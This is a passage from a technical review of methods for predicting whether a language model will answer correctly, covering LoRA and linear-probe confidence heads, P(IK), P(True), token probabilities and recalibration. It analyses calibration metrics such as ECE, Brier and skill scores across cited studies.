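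A LoRA adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Kapoor and colleagues used a rank $r$ of 8 and an $\alpha$ of 32. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have only 65,536. Each training run still took about one to three days of GPU time, far longer than fitting a linear probe.

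The training set had about 20,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, with 2,000 kept back to fit a temperature. An extra term in the loss penalised the model for changing its token probabilities from those of the original. This term mattered a lot for calibration. Averaged over the six models, it lowered the ECE from 29.9% to 10.8%, while raising the AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

Kapoor and colleagues tested the heads on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of model accuracy differed from human estimates by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 16.8 for string matching, so the labels still contained some noise.

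The baselines were token probabilities, a true-or-false prompt similar to P(True), stated confidence, and a sampling method that grouped ten answers by meaning. On multiple-choice questions, even the Probe, which leaves the model frozen, beat all of them. On open-ended questions, good performance required training the model's features along with the head. Sampling was sometimes well calibrated on open-ended questions, but it was poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained heads but was badly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

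Kapoor and colleagues varied the training set from 200 to 20,000 examples and found that about 1,000 graded answers were enough for the trained heads to beat the simpler baselines. More data kept helping, but the gains were smaller beyond about 5,000 answers.

They concluded that training through the model is necessary for good performance. Their comparison supports a narrower claim, that training through the model works better than probing only the last layer. Kale later found that the calibration of linear probes often got worse in the final layers, so a frozen probe at a middle layer might have closed some of the gap. There is still good evidence that the adapters helped, because LoRA + Prompt trained on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended questions than a Probe trained on open-ended ones.

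Better ranking did not always bring better calibration. On coding problems, which were not in the training data, LoRA + Prompt raised LLaMA-2 7B's AUROC from 56.9% with the true-or-false prompt to 80.0%, but ECE also rose, from 41.0% to 46.4%. The model solved only 3.2% of the problems, so an ECE that high means that the average predicted chance of being correct was above 40%. For Mistral 7B, which solved 27.4%, LoRA + Prompt improved both measures, raising AUROC from 66.2% to 85.1% and lowering ECE from 70.2% to 21.4%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that one model could learn to predict another model's errors, so such heads may not rely on self-knowledge at all.

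### Reading before or after the answer

Unlike a question-only head, an answer-aware head can take into account which answer the model sampled. With greedy decoding, the question already determines the answer, so there is no sampling randomness to account for. An answer-aware head can still predict better than a question-only head, because by then the model has done more computation and has a complete answer to compare with the question.

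Kale compared linear probes applied before and after the model answered factual, logical and mathematical questions. Each time, the prompt asked the model for its confidence, and the probe read the prompt's last token. The probes applied after the answer had lower calibration error through most of the network in all three areas.

Kale also tried to get some of this benefit without generating an answer. The method first trains a post-answer probe on right-or-wrong labels. A question-only head then learns to match that probe's output $t_i$ instead of the labels, by minimising

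$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the head's prediction for question $i$. Kale reports that this recovered much of the improvement in calibration. The head still sees only the hidden state from before the answer, so it can't gain any information at test time. The likely benefit is in training, where a target of 0.6 tells the head more about a borderline question than a label of 0 or 1.

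A head can also read hidden states from different places in an answer. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes three designs for heads that read generated code: a probe on one token of the response, a probe on several hidden states joined end to end, and a network that takes the hidden states of all the code tokens in sequence. Joining hidden states gives the probe many more inputs, which makes overfitting more likely. The sequence design could help find which line of a program is wrong, which a single score for the whole answer can't do.

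*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests whether a signal read after the answer adds anything to question-level P(IK). Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions. For each question, the model then received a new prompt containing the question and its first answer, followed by a request for a yes-or-no verdict on that answer and then a request for a second answer. A linear probe read the hidden state at the newline token right after the first answer, at layer 30 of 62. The request for a verdict came later in the prompt, so it couldn't affect that hidden state.

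The researchers started with a regression on the measured P(IK) from 20 samples, the model's stated confidence, its verdict and the average log probability of its answer tokens. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958 for predicting whether the model would change its answer, and from 0.915 to 0.934 for predicting whether the second answer would be right. The second gain is small, but the baseline is hard to beat because it includes an actual count of right answers, which a P(IK) head could only estimate. Neither test measures how much the newline adds when predicting whether the first answer is right, which is what self-knowledge heads usually predict.

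The study also compared the weights of a probe for the model's verdict with those of a probe for P(IK). Their cosine similarity was 0.007, which means they were nearly perpendicular. The researchers took this as evidence that the two signals are independent. It is weaker evidence than the AUROC gains, because perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores when the dimensions of the hidden state are correlated.

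An intervention gives some evidence that the model uses the information at the newline. The researchers scrambled the answer tokens, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state only at the newline, at layer 30, recovered about 74% of that ability. Probes could also predict the verdict at two later tokens, but restoring the hidden states there did nothing, so a probe can work well at a position that the model doesn't rely on.

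### Which layer, and how many examples

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model. They tested every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger ones. AUROC was generally poor in the early layers, rose until about the middle of the network and then levelled off.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer, counting from 0 | AUROC on held-out TriviaQA |
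|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14 | 0.804 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 32 | 16 | 0.796 |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 36 | 18 | 0.734 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 22 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 64 | 44 | 0.735 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 80 | 76 | 0.826 |

The best layers range from just before the middle of the model to almost the end, but the exact choice makes little difference where performance levels off across layers. For Llama 3.1 8B, layers 14 and 16 had AUROCs within 0.001 of each other when the researchers rechecked them. The best layer for trivia may be a poor choice for other tasks. On simple arithmetic, the trivia direction for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.835 at layer 76 and 0.979 at layer 32.

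In Kale's results, calibration was also typically best near the middle layers. Averaged over five models, ECE was typically lowest around layers 16 to 24 and often rose towards the last layers. This range is approximate because the models had different depths and Kale tested only every eighth layer. For a new model, it makes sense to start a little past the middle and check a few layers on either side.

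Choosing the layer with the best test score makes a head look better than it is, because its lead over the other layers will be partly luck. Di Cicco avoided this with nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer using only the training data and then scores the chosen head once on the test data. The chosen layer varied across 50 random splits, with layer 30 chosen 16 times and layer 29 chosen 13 times, but the layers hardly differed in AUROC. Di Cicco tested only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so the study can't show whether a middle layer would have done better.

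A difference-of-means direction needs few examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got a usable direction from 160 trivia questions, and a direction from 2,560 questions matched one from the full set of 48,540. The sampling error of an average falls with the square root of the number of examples, so 2,560 questions make the two averages that define the direction four times as precise as 160 do. After that, noise in the averages is no longer the main limit. The larger models needed fewer examples, and predicting success on arithmetic needed the most.

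The figure of 160 does not include the 10,000 questions used to choose the layer. Someone with only 160 graded answers could pick a middle layer without testing and would probably do almost as well on trivia. But they would also need some of those answers to turn scores into probabilities.

### The same recipe for code

Di Cicco used a question-only head to predict whether programs written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would pass their tests. The model solved 40.1% of 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark on its first attempt. The head read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and had an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks.

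Longer prompts often describe harder tasks, so the probe might have been measuring length. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, and non-linear models using length did no better. Di Cicco then used a linear fit to predict each of the 2,560 dimensions from prompt length and subtracted the predictions. A probe trained on what remained still had an AUROC of 0.842, so length explains only a small part of the result.

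But length is only one clue to difficulty. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, so a head could also score well merely by recognising hard tasks. An assessor that read the text of each task would be a stronger baseline. The reported margin of ±0.008 on the 0.881 is probably too narrow, because all 50 splits reused the same 444 tasks.

### P(IK) for questions about images

In *Grounded or Guessing?*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt P(IK) as one of their baselines for five vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The head was an MLP on the frozen model's final-layer hidden state at the last prompt token. They trained it on 20,000 GQA questions about everyday scenes and tested it on about 30,500 questions that also covered medical images, financial charts and college exams. It averaged an AUROC of 76.6% and an ECE of 9.3%.

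P(IK) ranked answers better than two probes that read the model after its answer, SAPLMA at 72.9% and InternalInspector at 74.9%, although InternalInspector had a slightly lower ECE of 8.3%. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran 50 trials to tune P(IK) for each model and random seed, but kept the other two probes at their published settings. The result therefore shows that a well-tuned question-only head can compete with heads that read the answer. It doesn't show that the answer is useless, so it need not conflict with Kale's finding that later hidden states are more informative.

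The researchers' own method, BICR, also uses a copy of each question with a black image during training. For questions the model answers correctly, the loss penalises the head unless its confidence is at least a set margin higher with the real image than with the black one. After training, the head needs only the real image. BICR averaged an AUROC of 78.6% and an ECE of 7.1%. Some of its lead over P(IK) may come from tuning. Without its two extra loss terms, BICR has the same design and loss as P(IK), yet its AUROC was 75.3%, compared with 76.6% for P(IK). That 1.3-point difference is more than half of BICR's 2.1-point lead.

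A less visible choice affects calibration. Khanmohammadi and colleagues weighted the loss so that right and wrong answers counted equally overall. If right answers have weight $v$ and the model's chance of success on a question is $\mu$, the expected loss is

$$-v\mu\ln p - (1-\mu)\ln(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$p = \frac{v\mu}{v\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

which equals $\mu$ only when $v = 1$. One of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered 77.5% of the training questions correctly, so $v$ was $4{,}505/15{,}495 = 0.29$. For a question with a 77.5% chance of success, the loss then pushes the head towards a prediction of 0.50. The order of the predictions stays the same, so AUROC doesn't suffer, and dividing the predicted odds by $v$ would undo the shift. A head trained with this kind of weighting needs that correction, or a fresh recalibration, before anyone reads its output as a probability.

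## How well calibrated are the heads on familiar questions?

Kadavath and colleagues' larger heads were well calibrated on held-out trivia in 2022. Later linear probes usually are too, if they have enough training data and are tested on questions from the same dataset. Much of the evidence comes from Yang and colleagues (2026), who scored predictions against expected accuracy for three open models on seven datasets, with 100 sampled answers to each test question.

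The models were Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and gpt-oss-20b, which reasons before it answers. The seven datasets covered factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA), maths problems (GSM8K at school level, MATH-500 from competitions, and AIME from a harder competition), and exams (MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA). Average accuracy ranged from 1.9% for Olmo on SimpleQA to 95.8% for gpt-oss on GSM8K.

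Yang and colleagues avoided choosing a layer by averaging the hidden states of the last input token over the whole network:

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} h_l$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector that enters the first of $L$ layers. For Olmo, averaging turns 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers into one. In preliminary tests, the average worked better than any single layer, and a small neural network did no better than a linear probe. Each model and dataset had its own probe.

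They compared the probes with two ways of asking the model. For stated confidence, they asked the model how likely it was to answer the question correctly and told it to reason before giving a probability, which takes about as much compute as a full answer. For P(True), they used their version described earlier, in which the prompt includes only the question.

### Recalibration with isotonic regression

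Comparing a trained probe with an untrained prompt is a little unfair because only the probe has learned from graded answers. Yang and colleagues therefore also recalibrated the other two scores, using isotonic regression on the probe's training questions.

Isotonic regression replaces each score with a new value, chosen so that a higher score never gets a lower value. Sort $n$ training questions by score and let $\hat\mu_i$ be the measured accuracy on question $i$. The method finds the values $g_i$ that solve

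$$\min_{g_1 \le g_2 \le \cdots \le g_n} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - \hat\mu_i)^2$$

Suppose a model states confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 equally often, and its accuracies at those levels are 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.80. The two middle accuracies are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.40. It then maps a stated confidence of 0.6 to 0.20, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.40, and 0.9 to 0.80.

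*Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration in several languages, calls isotonic regression non-parametric, meaning that it doesn't assume a particular shape of curve. It can therefore correct more irregular distortions than the logistic recalibration $\sigma(\alpha z + \beta)$ described earlier, which fits only two numbers. But it can't put badly ordered scores into the right order, and if the scores are useless, it flattens them towards the average accuracy.

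Isotonic regression can also overfit when there are few examples. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to judge whether supplied answers to medical exam questions were right. This task differs from predicting a model's own success, but the calibration problem is the same. The average ECE was 0.341 for the raw probes, 0.135 after logistic recalibration and 0.234 after isotonic regression. The recalibration set had only about 100 statements, and Mishra and colleagues suspect that isotonic regression overfitted it.

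The raw figure also shows that training with cross-entropy doesn't guarantee calibration on new questions. Mishra and colleagues trained each probe on about 800 statements, far fewer than a typical hidden state has dimensions. Their average covers four writing styles, three of them new to the probe, but the raw ECE was at least 0.19 for every combination of model and style. Yang and colleagues had 7,473 training questions for TriviaQA and got an ECE of about 0.03 on all three models without recalibrating the probe.

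### Probing compared with asking

The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) measured against expected accuracy, with each model answering at half its recommended temperature. "Iso" marks scores after isotonic regression. Yang and colleagues report similar scores at the recommended temperatures.

| Model | Dataset | Stated confidence | Stated + iso | P(True) | P(True) + iso | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
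| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 0.288 | 0.168 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.119 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.131 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Olmo-3-7B | MMLU | 0.149 | 0.128 | 0.227 | 0.128 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.257 | 0.176 | 0.328 | 0.154 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 0.053 | 0.045 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.121 | 0.108 | 0.156 | 0.105 | 0.099 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 0.163 | 0.082 | 0.265 | 0.149 | 0.114 |
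| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MMLU | 0.090 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.096 | 0.095 |

For Olmo and Qwen, the probe is the best or practically tied for best on all three datasets, but recalibration removes much of its lead. On MMLU, recalibration moves Qwen's P(True) from 0.156 to 0.105, close to the probe's 0.099. Much of the apparent lack of self-knowledge was therefore due to badly scaled scores. On TriviaQA, the probe keeps a clear lead even after recalibration, so it must also be better there at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't.

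The recalibrated stated confidence of gpt-oss, by contrast, beat the probe on all three datasets, and by a wide margin on TriviaQA. At the recommended temperature and without recalibration, stated confidence had the best Brier score on five of the seven datasets, and the probe was best on TriviaQA and SimpleQA. On AIME, stated confidence scored 0.058 and the probe 0.097.

This may be partly because a model that reasons about its confidence can try to solve the problem first, while the probe reads only the hidden states from before any reasoning. But Olmo and Qwen could also reason when prompted to state their confidence, and they did much worse on trivia, so the extra computation can't be the whole explanation.

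Yang and colleagues also measured how well the scores rank questions. They used Spearman's rank correlation instead of AUROC because expected accuracy is a fraction. The correlation is 1 when the scores put the questions in exactly the right order and about 0 when the scores are unrelated to that order. On TriviaQA, the probe reached 0.64 for both Olmo and Qwen, compared with 0.34 and 0.32 respectively for stated confidence. For gpt-oss, stated confidence did slightly better than the probe, with 0.67 compared with 0.63.

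### A harder baseline

Yang and colleagues compare every method with random guessing, which predicts a random number between 0 and 1 and is easy to beat. A baseline that always predicts the model's average accuracy on the dataset is harder to beat. They don't report its Brier score, but we can calculate it from their other figures.

If the random prediction is $s$, its expected squared error on a question with expected accuracy $\mu$ is

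$$\int_0^1 (s-\mu)^2\,ds = \tfrac{1}{3} - \mu + \mu^2$$

Averaging over the questions gives the random baseline's score $U$. Write $m$ for the average of $\mu$ and $V$ for its variance across questions. The average of $\mu^2$ is $m^2 + V$, so

$$U = \tfrac{1}{3} - m + m^2 + V$$

Always predicting $m$ has a squared error of $(m-\mu)^2$, and the average of that is $V$. Rearranging gives the score we want:

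$$V = U - \tfrac{1}{3} + m - m^2$$

For Olmo on TriviaQA, $U$ is 0.2745 and $m$ is 0.4884, so $V$ is about 0.191. This baseline slightly favors the constant prediction because the averages come from the expected accuracies that Yang and colleagues used for evaluation. In practice, someone would have to estimate the average from other questions. The table uses the recommended temperatures, and the constant's scores are calculated rather than reported.

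| Model | Dataset | Average accuracy | Always predicting the average | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | TriviaQA | 48.8% | 0.191 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 60.4% | 0.192 | 0.116 |
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 65.1% | 0.158 | 0.103 |
| Olmo-3-7B | GSM8K | 93.3% | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 93.6% | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| gpt-oss-20b | GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.027 | 0.029 |

On TriviaQA, the probes remove 35% to 42% of the constant prediction's error. On GSM8K, they remove about a tenth of it for Olmo and Qwen and none for gpt-oss. The gpt-oss probe's low Brier score of 0.029 is about what always predicting 100% would get.

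The GSM8K gaps are only a few thousandths, too small to settle which prediction is better. When a model gets nearly everything right, very little prediction error is left to remove. The probes still carry some information on GSM8K, since their rank correlations with expected accuracy are 0.46 for Olmo, 0.41 for Qwen and 0.23 for gpt-oss.

The probes for Qwen and gpt-oss failed more clearly on GPQA. They scored 0.157 and 0.146, worse than the constant, which the same arithmetic puts at about 0.13 for both models. Qwen's probe had a rank correlation of −0.01, so it couldn't order the questions at all. The training set had only 348 questions, which is probably too few for a probe with thousands of weights. Olmo's probe did beat the constant, scoring 0.107 against 0.125.

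A Brier skill score expresses this comparison as a single number:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score of the head}}{\text{Brier score of the constant}}$$

The skill score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a head that is no better than the constant, and negative for one that is worse. Olmo's probe has a skill score of about 0.42 on TriviaQA. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) uses skill scores for probes that predict whether generated code is correct. For GPT-4o's programs on the HumanEval+ benchmark, some predictions had both an ECE and a skill score that rounded to zero, so they were well calibrated but no more useful than the constant.

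Average accuracy also makes it hard to compare calibration between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that controlling for accuracy can change which model ranks as better calibrated, and cites earlier work in which more accurate models scored better on standard measures. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows that trivial recalibration methods appear to be state of the art if one looks only at calibration and accuracy. In *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), a study of small models that decide when to search, the probes had ECEs of 0.034 to 0.052 on validation data, which is good calibration, but giving every question the same probability could match it.

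### Too few answers and too few questions

Measuring expected accuracy from few answers makes every question-only head look worse. As explained earlier, $k$ samples add $\mu(1-\mu)/k$ to the expected squared error on a question. For Olmo on TriviaQA, $\mu(1-\mu)$ averages about 0.059, so with 100 answers per question, sampling noise adds only 0.0006 to the Brier score. It would add 0.012 with five answers and 0.059 with one.

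The probe's score would then rise from 0.110 to about 0.121 with five answers and 0.169 with one. The constant's score would also rise, to 0.250 with one answer. The probe's skill would therefore fall from 0.42 to 0.32 with one answer, even though its predictions hadn't changed.

*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) provides a second benchmark with this kind of score. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues translated 3,000 competition maths problems into nine languages, sampled five answers to each version, and trained linear probes to predict the share that were correct. They compared each prediction with each of the five answers separately, so the Brier score includes the full sampling noise.

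For Qwen3-4B, probes trained and tested in the same language averaged an ECE of 0.031, a Brier score of 0.183 and an AUROC of 0.758 over the nine languages. The model's accuracy ranged from 14.5% in Swahili to 63.0% in Chinese. Always predicting the model's accuracy $m$ in each language would give an average Brier score of about 0.226, the mean of $m(1-m)$. The probes' skill relative to that baseline is about 0.19, a modest gain.

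Noise in the labels matters much less in training, because it averages out over thousands of questions. Yang and colleagues retrained their probes with 10 answers per question instead of 100, which cut the work of making the labels by 90%. On GSM8K, no Brier score changed by more than 0.001. On TriviaQA, Olmo's went from 0.110 to 0.112, Qwen's from 0.116 to 0.108 and gpt-oss's from 0.103 to 0.086. There is no obvious reason why noisier labels should help, so the gpt-oss result suggests that a probe's score can vary by nearly 0.02 for reasons unrelated to label quality. Smaller differences between methods may therefore not show that one is better.

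Drawing more answers doesn't help if there are too few questions. Suppose a head is perfectly calibrated, and an ECE calculation puts $n$ questions in each bin. The average accuracy in a bin will still differ from the average prediction by chance. If $B$ is the head's Brier score against expected accuracy, the typical gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}} \approx 0.8\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

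The TriviaQA test set had 1,000 questions. With ten bins of 100 and a Brier score of 0.110, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of about 0.027 by chance. Olmo's probe had an ECE of 0.031, so it may be almost perfectly calibrated on this dataset. AIME had only 90 test questions, or nine per bin, and the same calculation gives 0.088. The probe's ECE of 0.112 on AIME is therefore weak evidence of bad calibration.

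A head that predicts the same probability for every question puts them all in one bin, where chance gaps between predicted probability and accuracy are smallest. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) makes the general point that always predicting the average gets a lower calibration error than honest, informative forecasts under the existing measures it examines. On a small test set, the head with the lowest ECE can therefore be the one that distinguishes questions least.

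### Predicting success over several attempts

Someone who can check answers automatically may want to know the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts will succeed. As shown earlier, this is $1-(1-p)^k$ for an expected accuracy of $p$. Yang and colleagues applied this formula to their probes' predictions for MATH-500 and compared the results with the measured success rates. They also tested a forecast of 0 or 1 based on one graded answer. The table gives the mean squared errors.

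| Model | Forecast based on | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | One graded answer | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.075 | 0.094 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Probe | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | One graded answer | 0.054 | 0.087 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Qwen3-8B | Probe | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.021 |
| gpt-oss-20b | One graded answer | 0.027 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.063 |
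| gpt-oss-20b | Probe | 0.027 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.006 |

The probe predicts the result of a single attempt about as well as seeing one graded answer does, and it takes almost no compute. Its advantage over one graded answer grows with more attempts because a model that fails once will often succeed later. For gpt-oss, asking the model how confident it is works just as well as the probe. In a separate comparison on the same problems, both methods had errors of 0.010 at 4 attempts and 0.003 at 64.

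The errors fall partly because the dataset is easy. The three models solve 83% to 96% of MATH-500 on average, and after 64 attempts they will have solved almost all of it. With 64 attempts, any predicted $p$ of 0.07 or more gives a forecast of at least 0.99, so even a poor estimate of $p$ is good enough.

The probes did much worse on AIME. Qwen solves 21% of those problems on average, and its probe's error rose from 0.058 for one attempt to 0.139 for 4, 0.250 for 16 and 0.299 for 64. Always forecasting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. Putting the measured expected accuracies into the formula gave errors of at most 0.004, so the formula itself didn't cause the probe's large errors.

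The probe's ECE on these problems was only 0.053, so it was fairly well calibrated for single attempts. But calibration is a property of averages, and the formula is very sensitive to small values of $p$. If a model always solves one of 20 problems and never solves the other 19, a head that predicts 0.05 for each problem is perfectly calibrated. Over 16 attempts, the formula turns 0.05 into 0.56, but the model still solves only one problem in 20. A head trained on whether any of 16 answers is right would avoid this error, though training it would take at least 16 graded answers per question.

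## Do the heads beat the model's own token probabilities?

A model's token probabilities take almost no extra compute and need no graded answers, so a trained head has to beat them to be worth building. Heads usually do rank answers better than raw token probabilities. But in most of these comparisons, only the head is trained on graded answers. Its lead is often much smaller when researchers also train a predictor on the token probabilities.

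### What token probabilities measure

Token probabilities depend on wording as well as facts, as the "Thomas Jefferson" example showed. Suppose we ask a model who the first US president was, and it gives 0.50 to "Washington", 0.45 to "George Washington" and 0.05 to a wrong name. Each right answer looks doubtful on its own, but the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly. Kadavath and colleagues used a similar example to explain why they would not expect calibrated probabilities unless the model sees the answer options first.

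Now suppose that for the third president the model gives 0.50 to "Jefferson", 0.45 to "Adams" and 0.05 to "Monroe". The three probabilities are the same as before, but the expected accuracy is only 0.50. Any formula that uses only these probabilities gives both questions the same score.

Grouping the answers by meaning distinguishes the two questions. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, and it is 0.86 for both questions before grouping. Adding the probabilities of the two ways of writing Washington's name lowers the first question's entropy to 0.20, while the second's stays at 0.86. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy applies this idea to a handful of sampled answers.

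The benefit of grouping answers by meaning depends on the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) compares semantic entropy, which uses this grouping, with the probability of the whole answer string as ways to detect wrong answers. For one model, grouping raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.664 to 0.884, but on a set of medical questions the AUROC was 0.690 without grouping and 0.688 with it.

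Wording also affects the probabilities of single tokens. In an example from *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a model writes "At" with a probability of 0.252, having given 0.222 to "After" and 0.173 to "Now". The low probability may only mean that the sentence could have begun in several ways. Wrong answers can also get high probabilities, because a model trained to imitate people's writing may repeat their common mistakes.

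The problem of wording largely disappears when the model chooses between lettered options, because each answer is then a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of tests in this format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

### Loss and entropy in 2022

For open-ended questions, Kadavath and colleagues also tried three signals that need no trained head. The simplest was the model's average loss on its own greedy answer, the mean of $-\ln p$ over the answer's tokens. They took the mean because a sum grows with the answer's length, and harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions.

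The second signal was the entropy of the answer distribution. They sampled 200 answers to each question and averaged their total losses:

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[-\sum_i \ln P(a_i \mid Q, a_1, \ldots, a_{i-1})\Big]$$

The idea was that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it, while one that doesn't will make up a different answer each time. This formula treats every string as a separate answer, so it has the Washington problem. It also sums the loss over all tokens, so its value tends to be higher for long answers.

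For the third signal, the researchers put 30 sampled answers one after another in a single context and measured the average loss over the whole sequence. If most of the answers are "Jefferson", the model can easily predict the later ones from the earlier ones, and the loss is low. Varied answers are harder to predict, so the loss is higher.

All three signals partly separated the TriviaQA questions that the 52-billion-parameter model knew from those it didn't. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, entropy became less useful as the models grew. Larger models solved harder problems, but often with a variety of correct programs. Four equally likely programs have an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, whether they are correct or wrong. The loss on many answers in one context also became less useful with model size, probably for the same reason. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that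 entropy was not a robust measure of what a model knows, especially for larger models.

### Asking the model to check its answer

P(True) avoids much of the wording problem because the model only has to choose between two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". In the 2022 experiments, the model sampled an answer and then judged it.

With a fixed prompt and no examples from the task, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well for the largest model, but its calibration was poor. Typical values were close to 0.5, and almost every sampled answer to an arithmetic question scored above 0.5. Adding 20 examples from the task mainly improved calibration rather than ranking.

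Showing the model several of its own answers also helped, significantly on short-answer tasks but less on programs and worked maths solutions. Before judging "James Monroe", the model might see a list of five sampled answers in which Thomas Jefferson appears twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each. The list gives the model some of the information that entropy measures, and the model can also recognise different wordings of the same answer. Using both the 20 examples and the five answers gave the best Brier score on every task.

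Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. The best version of P(True) also takes far more computation than a question-only head, because the model must generate five answers and then process a long prompt.

### Probes on the answer tokens

Many tokens in a long answer have little to do with whether it is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) therefore focused on the exact answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They located these tokens by matching strings or by asking a language model to extract them, then trained linear probes on the hidden states there and compared the probes with token probabilities.

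The experiments covered ten datasets and four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives AUROCs for two of the models on four of the datasets. The mean, minimum and maximum are taken over the probabilities of the tokens in the exact answer. In Winobias, the model has to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to, and in Movies, it has to name the actor who played a given character.

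| Model | Dataset | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | Probe on answer | Probe at end of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Movies | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | Winobias | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | Math | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
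| Mistral 7B Instruct | Movies | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Winobias | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Math | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The minimum is usually the best of the three probabilities, because one doubtful token is enough to make a name or number wrong. The maximum is nearly useless, probably because most answers contain at least one token that is easy to predict.

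Some of the probe's apparent advantage over token probabilities comes from using the exact answer tokens. For Mistral 7B Instruct on TriviaQA, the minimum token probability had an AUROC of only 0.59 over the whole response and 0.74 over the exact answer alone, while the probe reached 0.85. The choice of tokens therefore accounted for more than half of the gap between 0.59 and 0.85.

Orgad and colleagues conclude that their probe beats the other methods in every case, which is slightly too strong. On TriviaQA, the base Mistral 7B's minimum token probability did as well as the probe. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the same model's mean logit over the exact answer had an AUROC of 0.93, above the probe's 0.84. Strangely, the mean probability over the same tokens had an AUROC of 0.02, an almost perfect ranking in reverse. The test has only three possible answers, so these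 extreme scores may reflect how the model writes each label rather than how sure it is.

P(True) did poorly in this study, with AUROCs of 0.57 for Mistral 7B on TriviaQA and 0.53 on Winobias. But Orgad and colleagues left out the 20 examples and the extra answers that had helped in Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 study, and their models were much smaller than the largest in that study.

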